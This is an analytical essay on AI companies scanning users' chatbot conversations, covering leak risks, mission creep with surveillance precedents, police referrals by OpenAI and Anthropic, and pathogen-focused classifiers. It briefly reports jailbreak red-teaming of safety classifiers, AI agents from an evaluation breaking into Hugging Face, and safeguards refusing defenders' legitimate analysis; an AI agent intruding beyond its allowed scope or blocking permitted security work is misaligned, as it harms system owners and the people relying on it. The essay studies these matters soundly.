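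Mike German, a former FBI agent quoted by The Star, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police, who can't do much with reports that aren't "timely, relevant and actionable". Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, said that deciding whether a threat is urgent involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they could carry it out. A company can do some of that work before it calls the police, but every extra search reveals more about a person who is probably innocent.

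### What a leak could expose

The archive a company needs to compare conversations over time could leak. Jonas and Harper warn that large collections of personal data attract outsiders and dishonest insiders. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that reviewed chats can remain in storage for up to three years after the user deletes them. One company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety software gave them for seven years.

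If a company flagged a million innocent people a year and kept their conversations for two years, it would have files on about 2 million of them. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year that someone stole the files, and that each person would then lose $10,000 worth of privacy. The expected loss would be $200 million a year, a fifth of the privacy cost in the main example. Monitoring wouldn't cause all of that loss, because many users want the company to save their old chats anyway. It would add the harm from exposing conversations that users had deleted, and from exposing the flag itself, which could make an innocent person look like a terrorist to an employer or a foreign government.

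Storing conversations for less time would reduce this risk but make it harder to spot someone who spreads his questions over many months. Encryption and strict limits on staff access would help without that drawback. These protections matter most for conversations in which someone got past the chatbot's refusals, because a thief might want the chatbot's answers.

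## Whether a system built for catastrophes spreads to other uses

Once a company stores its users' conversations and employs people to read them, it can start looking for something new with little extra work. Many people who would otherwise accept such reading to prevent a pandemic oppose it for that reason. They expect a scanner used to find pathogen work this year to be used against drug dealing in a few years, and against political dissent after that. Critics call this mission creep, the spread of a power beyond the purpose that justified it. This has happened to some security powers but not all, so the claim has to be precise enough to check.

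### What would count as creep

The American law professor Eugene Volokh analysed how such spreading works in "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision that a person may like materially raises the chance that others will later make a decision that the person opposes. The two decisions need no logical connection, so the fact that anyone can tell a plague from a burglary does not rule out a slide from monitoring for one to monitoring for the other.

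One of his mechanisms is lower costs. A city may put up street cameras to deter muggers, with no plan to recognise faces. Once it has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition is cheap, and voters who would never have paid for the whole system may agree to the addition. With chatbots, the expensive parts are building the scanner and the archive, training reviewers and establishing contacts in police forces. A company that has done all of this can start looking for a new offence by rewriting a few paragraphs of instructions.

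Attitudes can change too, because people tend to assume that whatever the law allows is reasonable. Voters and judges seldom fight a minor change, so a series of minor changes can lead to a result they would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. A win also gives a campaign political momentum, because it makes further wins look likely, which attracts supporters and discourages opponents. Volokh adds that when people evade a rule, they create pressure for a stricter one. If attackers moved to unmonitored chatbots, a government that had already accepted monitoring would have an argument for extending it to those chatbots.

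In a 2021 article, the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defined the related idea of function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data system properly does. Systems often acquire new uses, and most of these are ordinary innovation. For Koops, creep happens when a new use changes the character of the system but the people responsible treat it as routine, so nobody holds the debate it deserves. An extension that a parliament openly debates may still be a bad idea, but it isn't creep in his sense.

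A critic who blames an early use for a later one must therefore show that the later use depended on the earlier one, since otherwise they were separate decisions. The critic must also show that the people who approved the earlier use would probably have refused the later one if someone had proposed it at the start. Tsunami warning centres, for example, now receive data from sensors that governments installed around the world to detect nuclear tests. This use meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody would have objected to it.

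An expected-value calculation can include the risk that scanning will spread to other uses. Suppose that scanning for pathogen work raises the chance of later scanning for every kind of crime from 30% to 40%, and that the wider scan would take another $10 worth of privacy a year from each of a billion users. The narrow scan is responsible only for the extra ten percentage points, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. That equals the whole privacy loss in the main example, so including it would double the reduction in risk needed to break even, to 1 in 50,000. Blaming the narrow scan for the full 40% would overstate the loss fourfold. The wider scan might also prevent some crimes, which would count in its favour.

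### What happened to earlier security powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials defended it as a way to fight terrorism. One section let federal agents search a home secretly and tell the owner later, if a judge agreed that immediate notice could spoil an investigation. The federal courts' administrative office reported 11,129 requests for these delayed-notice warrants or for longer delays in the year to September 2013, up from 3,970 three years earlier. Drug cases accounted for 9,401 of the 11,129 requests and terrorism cases for 51, fewer than one in 200.

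These figures fit the two conditions badly, though critics often cite them as proof of mission creep. The section covered every federal crime from the day it passed, and appeals courts had already accepted secret searches in some drug cases. Congress had given agents a general power at a time when terrorism dominated the debate, so they could use it against drug dealers without extending a terrorism power.

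Britain's best-known example is the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, or RIPA, which newspapers came to call an anti-terror law. In 2008 officials from Poole Borough Council spent about three weeks secretly watching a mother and her children to check whether the family lived in a popular school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully. The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 RIPA operations by 372 councils over two years, an average of about a dozen a year each.

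But Parliament passed RIPA before the September 11 attacks, largely to give existing surveillance a legal basis before the Human Rights Act took effect. Councils had already followed people suspected of benefit fraud without such a law. RIPA gave them a procedure for doing so, though having a form to fill in may have made trivial cases feel official.

RIPA's rules on phone records are better evidence. At first they gave access to the police, the tax authorities and the intelligence agencies. In 2002 ministers proposed adding local councils and many other public bodies, but withdrew the plan after a public outcry. A narrower version passed the next year. It let councils find out who owned a number but not where the phone had been. Both conditions are more or less met, because councils used a system that Parliament had built for more serious investigators, and the public had rejected a broader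 extension only a year before. But councils made few of the requests, about 1,500 of roughly 500,000 in 2008.

The clearest American case is Section 702, a 2008 law that lets the National Security Agency collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a warrant for each target. The agency also collects the messages Americans send to those foreigners. The FBI receives part of the data and can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. By the government's count, the FBI made up to 3.4 million such searches in the year to November 2021, though more than half concerned one investigation into foreign hackers. A court opinion released in 2023 described searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests and one batch search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of the names or other identifiers in that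 batch had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

The FBI could read those messages without a warrant only because another agency had already collected them. It is hard to imagine Congress approving warrantless searches for information about political donors in 2008. The number of searches fell to about 57,000 in 2023, after the FBI tightened its rules, and to about 5,500 in 2024, when Congress banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI also changed how it counted searches, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

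One large programme, the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records, kept to its purpose of counterterrorism. In 2012 analysts searched the records starting from fewer than 300 phone numbers. In 2009 the supervising court learned that the NSA had broken the rules by checking new records every day against a list of about 17,800 numbers, only about 1,900 of which had met the required standard. But that list was still for finding terrorists, and there is no public evidence that the database was used for ordinary policing before Congress ended the programme in 2015.

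| Later use | Did it depend on the earlier measure? | Would legislators have refused it at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed-notice warrants in drug cases | Partly, because some courts already allowed them | No, the law covered all federal crimes |
| Covert watching by British councils | Hardly, because councils already did it | In trivial cases, probably |
| Phone records for British councils | Yes | Probably, since ministers had to withdraw a broader plan in 2002 |
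| FBI searches of Section 702 data for protesters and donors | Yes | Almost certainly |
| NSA phone records for ordinary crime | No such use is known | Almost certainly |

These cases can't show how often security powers spread to other uses, because they are famous ones and nobody keeps a list of the powers that were used only as legislators intended. They do suggest that spread is most likely where searching is easy and no court limits it to a single purpose. A secret search of a house takes a team of agents and a judge's approval every time, but an FBI agent could search the Section 702 data in seconds. An AI company's archive is much more like the Section 702 data. The phone records were just as easy to search, but a court had approved a single purpose for them and checked how analysts used them.

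### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

AI companies are too new for the same kind of test, but one case has already changed what they do. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and after human review the company closed it but did not tell the police. Reports differ on who decided not to tell them. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to management, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert* (2026) attributes it to the employees who had debated it.

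Van Rootselaar then used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it didn't link the two accounts. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and reported that account to the police as well.

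In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained why the company had not reported the account to the police in June. Its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold at the time. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today.

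O'Leary said in the letter that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", probably before the shooting, although the letter is often read as a promise to lower the threshold. Her new promises were to keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government's help, to set up the direct contacts with Canadian police that the ministers had asked for, to get better at catching banned users who return, and to review periodically how sensitive the automated detectors for violence should be. In April the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

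Several of Volokh's mechanisms are visible here. A permanent contact makes each future report easier. A massacre also pushes companies toward reporting more, because ministers summon a company that failed to report a killer, while hardly anyone hears about a harmless user whom the police visited by mistake. But a dangerous user whom the police don't visit may go on to kill, which is a good reason for a company to change its policy. The shooting is evidence that the old threshold was too high, although we can't tell from it how many harmless people will be reported under the new one.

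### Canada's bill

The Canadian government then proposed *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which had its first reading on June 10. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require operators of large chatbots to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, and to take "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations".

Whether this amounts to a duty to inform on users depends on the details. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article hostile to the bill, says that section 51 would make chatbot services refer conversations about suicide, self-harm or harming others to suitable crisis services. It warns that these could include the police, since the section doesn't define them. Under section 58(1), a company would have to tell the commission what criteria, if any, it uses for passing a chat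 to the police when someone may kill or seriously injure another person, but the bill apparently wouldn't set those criteria itself.

The bill also has a clause headed "Proactive search of content not required". It seems to follow the American arrangement for child abuse images, with the same loophole for a company that stops searching. However, ministers had already pressed OpenAI in a meeting to do more.

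Under related rules, social media companies' safety plans would have to describe how they notify the police, according to the Canadian law firm BLG (2026). When a social media company tells a user what it did about a flagged post, the bill would bar it from revealing any report it made to the police. This protects investigations, but a person whom the company wrongly reported might not find out from the company.

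The government tabled its assessment of the bill's effect on constitutional rights on October 19, while the bill was still before Parliament. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect. The bill's provisions on referring users deal with crises and threats to individuals, and the bill did not grow out of concern about pandemics. It is also being debated in public, whereas the change Koops describes is imperceptible.

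### How much OpenAI passes on

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police or other authorities between July and September. It called them referrals about violence and wrote that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not give an earlier figure for comparison, name the countries, report the number of arrests, or separate threats to particular people from wider plots.

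If the rate stayed the same, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, or one for every 1.25 million users if the service had a billion. But in the earlier examples, a wrongful police visit did a hundred times as much harm as a reviewer opening an innocent person's chats. If a tenth of the 800 referrals were mistakes, they would do $80 million of harm a year, nearly as much as 10,000 such reviews would.

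OpenAI supported its statement with links to two news reports, both about threats to individuals. One covered a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other covered a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of planning, in chats with ChatGPT that went on for two months, to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and says that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators had only half the conversation from which to judge what he meant.

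OpenAI makes far more reports about child abuse than referrals about violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, or more than 300 for every violence referral, assuming a steady rate of both. The law requires these reports, and many come from matching files against known images, so the numbers mostly reflect a separate duty and more mechanical detection.

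In the same six months, governments made 620 requests to OpenAI for information other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police about violence in three months, so it seems to report violence on its own initiative more often than governments demand the content of chats. The comparison is rough, because one request can cover many accounts and a referral may include only a few messages. It still suggests that warrants, which courts have spent years arguing over, now cover fewer disclosures than OpenAI's own referrals do.

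Other measures against violence have expanded as well. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this kept happening. Each of these steps is modest and makes sense, but Volokh's small steps would also look that way if viewed individually.

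None of the figures refers to biology. OpenAI has not said whether any of its 200 referrals concerned a pathogen, and neither of the two cases it publicised did.

### Arrests in Florida and Israel

Anthropic's first widely reported case also involved guns. On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the investigators' account that Anthropic's software picked up the messages and a human review team read them and told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors filed a felony charge on September 30. The case became more widely known in October. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a report that counted at least three such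 conversations reaching the police since August. Anthropic had not commented publicly, so the account of its role comes from the arrest report.

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since September 10, allows the company to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That threshold is much lower than mass death, and serious harm to property could include much ordinary crime.

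The woman later said she used AI like a diary, according to the sheriff. The Florida law behind the charge covers threats of a mass shooting that someone sends or posts in a way that lets another person see them. A threat in a paper diary would not normally qualify. If prosecutors argue that her words qualified because Anthropic's staff could read them, then monitoring will have uncovered an offence that might not have existed if no one could read her words.

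The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* reports that Israeli police arrested a 41-year-old man from Katzrin, in the north, after receiving information about his conversation with an AI application. He had allegedly asked how to deprive his wife of her freedom without bloodshed, threatened to shoot her otherwise, and asked the chatbot to delete the conversation. Police seized a gun he owned legally. His wife told them he had also threatened her directly, and prosecutors charged him on November 29 with two counts of making threats. Reports of the case disagree about which company was involved.

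The newspaper didn't name the company behind the tip, and the police have not explained how the chat reached them. Kraus (2026), in an early news flash on the Israeli site ynet, named ChatGPT. Israelinfo's *Katzrin resident discussed killing his wife with ChatGPT and was arrested* did too. It quoted the police as saying that the tip came from an "international" body, which it guessed was OpenAI. But Zman Israel's *Your chatbot is really an informer for the regulator* (2026), a commentary that cites the indictment, says the man was using Claude. The chatbot was probably Claude, since an indictment is better evidence than a guess, but the police have not publicly confirmed that Anthropic sent the tip.

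In both cases the police could check more than the words themselves: a gun in one case and, in Israel, a wife's account of threats she had received. Neither case came close to the scale of catastrophe that supporters of reading conversations have in mind, though the threat against the sheriff's office could have become a mass shooting.

### Did monitoring for violence grow out of monitoring for biology?

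The dates at OpenAI suggest that the company scanned for threats from angry husbands before it scanned for attempts to cause pandemics, so these arrests are not good evidence that a system built for catastrophes spread to other uses.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Released a moderation tool with categories for violence, hate, self-harm and sexual content, and none for biology |
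| April 2025 | Added a monitor for biological and chemical requests when it launched its o3 model |
| June 2025 | Banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account for violent content, and published its plans for monitoring biology |
| By February 2026 | Loosened its criteria for reporting violence to the police |
| October 2026 | Disclosed more than 200 referrals in a quarter and announced that ChatGPT would be able to end violent chats |

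Software for recognising violent text existed before ChatGPT, and nearly three years before the dedicated biology monitor. The team that banned the shooter's account applied rules about violence, in the same month that OpenAI was still describing its biology plans to the public. OpenAI set up its internal channel for worrying accounts after the Cybertruck explosion of January 2025, which did not involve disease.

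Anthropic's public record is less complete. Anthropic introduced strict classifiers for chemical and biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the reported arrests came more than a year later, as a critic would expect. But it had banned violent threats and used software to enforce its rules before May 2025. The public learned of Anthropic's reports to the police from the arrests, but the company may have started making them earlier.

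Biology monitoring looks more like a late addition to systems that companies had built for more common kinds of abuse. American phone surveillance has a similar history. USA Today reported in 2015 that the Drug Enforcement Administration began collecting bulk records of Americans' international calls in 1992, and that this programme became a model for the NSA's counterterrorism programme after September 11.

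### Creep or separate programmes

The case for treating the programmes as separate is fairly strong. If OpenAI switched off its biology monitor, its reviewers would still find the Brazilian farmer, so that use does not meet the condition of dependence. It is also hard to show public refusal, at least in Canada, where ministers complained that the company had reported too little. Threats of violence are also far more common than plots to use pathogens, and easier for the police to check.

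A rough calculation shows how the violence programme might be justified. Suppose that one referral in 100 prevented a death, valued earlier at $10 million, and one in ten led to a wrongful police visit, valued at $1 million. With 800 referrals a year, the benefit and the harm would each be $80 million. If one in 20 prevented a death, the benefit would be $400 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which figure is closer to the truth, and both leave out the cost of scanning everyone else. But an outsider could at least check these guesses against police records, whereas nobody can do that for the chance of stopping a pandemic.

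Critics have a better example of creep inside the violence programme. OpenAI reviewed an account in June 2025 and refused to report it, then told Canada eight months later that under its new rule it would report the same account. The new rule relies on a detection system that was already running, and puts it to a use the company had earlier rejected. That is close to a slippery slope in Volokh's sense. Whether it counts as creep for Koops depends on when OpenAI lowered its threshold, which O'Leary left vague. If the company did so after the massacre and then wrote to a minister about it, it hid nothing. But if it had done so months earlier and mentioned the change only when a minister asked, it made an important change without a debate.

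The catastrophe argument could still help justify scanning, much as terrorism helped justify delayed-notice warrants. People who defend scanning by pointing to engineered pandemics may win support for a whole system whose known referrals are about stalkers, family disputes and threats to shoot people. Most of those referrals may be justified, but the prospect of 10 million deaths has no bearing on any of them, and someone who accepted scanning because of that prospect has not agreed to its other uses.

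How much this spread matters depends on why a person accepted reading in the first place. For someone who maximises expected value, a scanner that prevents murders as well as pandemics is better than one that prevents only pandemics, provided the new use does more good than harm. Under a proportionality test, each use needs its own evidence, and the judge would ask whether something milder than a police visit would have protected the farmer's son. People who think reading wrongs the user will count every new category as another wrong. A government takeover of the whole system is a separate danger with much larger stakes, though the evidence for it is much weaker.

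Biology monitoring could still spread to other uses, even though violence monitoring didn't grow out of it. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models gave it an archive of business conversations that it had not kept before, and the FBI's searches were so easy because it had an archive to search. If a company searched records like these for tax fraud or leaks to journalists, both conditions would hold, because the company would have kept the records only to catch serious misuse, and customers who objected to storage would have objected far more to these searches. There is no public evidence that any company has done this.

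Outsiders would need to see referrals broken down by type of harm to notice such a change. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, with the first covering the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not promised to publish referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, and that it will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful". If a report gave only a total, readers could see that referrals had doubled but not whether the extra ones concerned bombs and toxins or lesser crimes such as burglary.

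## Whether reading can be confined to pathogen enhancement

Many people who dislike the idea of a company reading their chats would accept it if the company looked for a few extreme dangers and ignored everything else. Pathogen enhancement is the usual candidate, partly because hardly anyone needs a chatbot's help with it.

A company can't find the conversations about pathogens without scanning all the others. Software has to process even a conversation about a divorce to determine its topic. A limit to pathogen enhancement can therefore apply only to what the scanner flags, what a person then sees, what the company keeps and what it passes on.

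That could still be a strict limit. Suppose a scanner flags 0.05% of conversations and reports nothing else about them. A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. Each scan result would carry about 0.006 bits on average, so the company would learn about as much from scanning 160 conversations as from one coin toss. It would learn much more if the scanner also recorded a topic or wrote a summary, and more still if a reviewer read the text.

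### What counts as enhancing a pathogen

The United States Government (2026) issued its current definition of "dangerous gain-of-function" research in July, in a policy on which biological research it will fund. The definition covers research that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that stops hospitals from working properly. Federal agencies may not fund this research. If a project only might lead to one of the outcomes, an independent body must review it first.

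The table pairs each outcome with an example of ordinary work that raises similar questions. Much of that work would not meet the second condition, so it would remain allowed.

| Outcome in the policy | Ordinary work that raises similar questions |
|---|---|
| Making the agent more harmful | Finding out which genes make a bacterium dangerous |
| Weakening immunity or vaccines against it | Predicting which flu variants a vaccine will fail to stop |
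| Making it resist treatment or avoid detection | Testing how quickly bacteria become resistant to a new antibiotic |
| Making it more stable or easier to spread | Developing a live vaccine that survives without refrigeration |
| Changing which species or tissues it infects | Adapting a human virus to mice so that researchers can try out a drug |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible | Breeding mice that can catch a human disease |
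| Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | Studying why the 1918 influenza was so deadly |

Disease surveillance also overlaps with the definition. When bird flu turns up in cattle, scientists want to know whether it has acquired mutations that help it infect people, and someone trying to change the virus's host range would want to know about the same mutations. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* explains that researchers alter pathogens partly to predict how they will evolve and to design vaccines. It quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying that the policy defines its categories so broadly that shutting down the research in them would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

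Earlier American rules relied more on lists of named agents. The new policy replaces them with a judgement about risk, which can cover an organism nobody has thought to list. A list would be easier for a chat scanner to apply and much easier for an outsider to check, but a scanner that flagged every mention of a listed virus would flag most of the people who study it.

The people who apply the policy also have far more information and time than a classifier does. A scientist and at least five expert reviewers at their institution assess a written proposal, and the independent body then has about 90 days to consider it, whereas a classifier has perhaps a second to assess a conversation. Specialists still expect problems. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter controls, says that the ways of applying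 the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". According to Huxiu, a Chinese news site, about half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The definition also fits attackers badly, because it is meant to stop risky research rather than murder. It can cover a well-meaning scientist's work, but it doesn't cover someone who grows an ordinary pathogen to kill people. When Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo, it used an unenhanced strain, which was in fact a harmless vaccine strain. A scanner that flagged only enhancement would have missed the attempt. If the company widened the category to any help with growing or spreading a dangerous organism, the scanner would catch a group like Aum, but it would also flag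 a large part of microbiology.

The policy's definition also fits chatbots poorly because it mostly leaves out purely computational work, which a chatbot can help with. Even using software to design new forms of biological agents is mostly allowed, although the policy does cover a plan to make the result. A company that copied the government's definition would allow most of this design work, while a broader definition would flag scientists for work the government is willing to fund. Because the policy governs funding and isn't a criminal law, a user could fully meet its definition without committing a crime that a company could report.

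Anthropic changed its own limits on biology conversations in August, when it retrained its classifier after consulting experts inside and outside the company and rewriting the training rules. The new version should still trigger on dual-use research, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that virology and toxicology remain off limits. The people the classifier still catches are therefore mostly specialists, and Anthropic catches them deliberately.

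Human review doesn't always settle what users were doing. Campbell's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026) describes a collection of misuse case studies that Anthropic published in September. Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian report based on The New York Times, says that Anthropic blocked the accounts of several scientists without being able to establish whether they meant any harm. Blocking them may have been right, since losing a chatbot is a small harm next to a pandemic, but a review that can't establish intent would be a poor basis for sending the police.

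### What the classifiers achieve

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of classifiers that detect weapons-related content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. It allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, which the team used to train one classifier for users' messages and another for the chatbot's answers.

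The researchers tested a very cautious prototype of the classifiers by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with prizes of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten that were even half as complete as an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more tolerant version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of attempts to trick it, while the same chatbot without classifiers refused 14%.

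The tolerant version raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that the rise in refusals wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to 19 more refusals.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both burdens in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A program that needs very little computation screens every exchange, using numbers the chatbot already computed while writing its answer, and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of requests in real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% and reports that testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

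| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% more than before | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Dangers covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

These are good results for a filter that blocks answers, but they are not good enough for deciding whose chats a person should open. At the earlier rate of 200 conversations per user a year, a random error rate of 0.05% would flag almost 100 million of a billion users at least once a year. A company therefore needs a much stricter standard for human review than for a refusal, which usually annoys the user for a minute.

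The errors would fall mainly on biologists, so their error rate can be high even when the average is low. No published figure covers pathogen enhancement alone, and the biology classifier on Fable 5 seems to have been much less precise than the averages suggest. It diverted nearly every biology question at launch, so after an 85% cut in diversions it would still divert roughly one in seven if people kept asking the same questions.

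Classifiers may not become steadily more accurate, because companies become more cautious as their models become more capable. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for the model's cybersecurity classifiers because the model was better at hacking. These classifiers wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

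Cost could also make the limit harder to keep. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers against bioweapons come "close to 5% of total inference costs" on some models, where inference means running the models for users. He worries that competitors will drop their classifiers to save money. For a company that spent $10 billion a year running its models, 5% would be $500 million, or half the privacy cost in the main example, and 1% would be $100 million. If the cheaper design works as well for newer models, a company has less reason to drop its classifiers, but adding classifiers for other things also becomes cheaper.

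### How large is a catastrophe?

People who would permit reading conversations only when a catastrophe is at stake have to define how much harm counts as a catastrophe. State legislatures have begun to define this in laws that require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* compares these laws. It is an August 2026 survey by disclose.io, a group that promotes legal protection for security researchers.

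| Measure | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force since October 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect in January 2027 |
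| Massachusetts S 3228 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Pending in August 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Pending in August 2026 |

A New Jersey bill sets a lower threshold of 25 deaths. The pandemic in the main example kills 200,000 times as many people as the death threshold in California's law. A cyberattack could also meet the damage threshold by costing businesses $1 billion without injuring anybody.

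The argument from vast stakes doesn't apply to attacks this small. At the earlier value of $10 million per life, fifty deaths are a loss of $500 million. If reading takes $1 of privacy a year from each of a billion users, it would have to prevent two such attacks every year to break even. Supporters can fairly reply that a company already scanning for pathogens would pay little extra to scan for smaller attacks, but each new category produces more mistaken flags and leads reviewers to open more people's chats.

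None of these laws requires a company to read chats, and the thresholds may make little difference to what it blocks. The disclose.io survey points out that a company can't tell in advance which request will lead to 50 deaths, so it restricts any ability that might. The survey also says the laws will make filters stricter than they already are, but labels this an inference.

Cyberattacks show how the list of extreme dangers grows. Most of the measures name them alongside weapons, but the wording varies. Michigan's bill covers an attack "conducted by or assisted by" an AI model, which includes a human hacker who asks a chatbot for help. The California law and those modelled on it cover an attack in which the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. Michigan's wording therefore gives a company more reason to watch its users than California's, which mainly gives it reason to watch the AI.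 Connecticut also excludes tests that a computer system's owner has authorised, though a scanner would have trouble identifying them.

Adding cyberattacks makes work harder for the people who defend computers. After AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them. The staff had to use an open-weight model on their own machines.

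Amodei ranks biology above cyberattacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people on a large scale and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. Those reasons could support making pathogen enhancement the only entry on a list of threats that justify reading conversations. But he also writes that a more dangerous threat than biology may yet emerge, and he is probably right, so a permanently fixed list would be a mistake. A legislature could vote in public on each addition and set a threshold of, say, 10,000 deaths, which would exclude nearly every crime the police deal with.

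### When a reviewer finds a murder plan

Suppose the scanner flags a conversation about a virus. A reviewer opens it, sees that the user is a student who poses no pathogen threat, and then finds, a few paragraphs earlier, a detailed plan to kill a flatmate. The company opened the conversation only to look for pathogen work, and now has to decide what to do about the plan.

Under a strict ban on secondary use, the reviewer could not report the plan. De Mello Barreto suggests that a monitoring law could bar the police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophes, "even if other incidental harms are discovered". The ban would remove any temptation to use a pathogen scan as a pretext, and users could believe a promise that their other secrets were safe. But the flatmate may die when someone at the company could have prevented it. Many reviewers would break the rule, and few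 people would blame them.

Germany has such a ban for a different kind of record. Its law on motorway tolls for lorries forbids using toll data for anything else, including criminal investigations. From 2008 a lorry driver fired at other vehicles on German motorways more than 700 times. The federal police couldn't search the toll records for him, so they built a second system for watching drivers, with their own number-plate readers, and arrested him in 2013. The police kept to the ban, but it delayed their investigation.

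An exception for imminent death would let the reviewer warn the police about the flatmate but not report drugs or unpaid tax. American law already allows companies to give such warnings in an emergency. If the scan is confined to pathogens, the exception should rarely be needed. The global homicide rate is roughly six a year for every 100,000 people, so among 10,000 people whose chats reviewers open, fewer than one a year will kill someone. If one in ten of those killers had described the plan in the part the reviewer read, the exception would be needed about once every 17 years.

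Empty threats are much more common than murders, though, and reviewers can't always tell them apart. Most of the harm from the exception would therefore fall on people who were angry or writing fiction. Companies can also broaden what counts as "imminent," as OpenAI did when it loosened its criteria for reporting violence. A stricter version could require an identifiable victim and a second reviewer's agreement. It could also let the police use the conversation to protect the victim but not as evidence in court, so that prosecutors would gain nothing from searching chats for other crimes.

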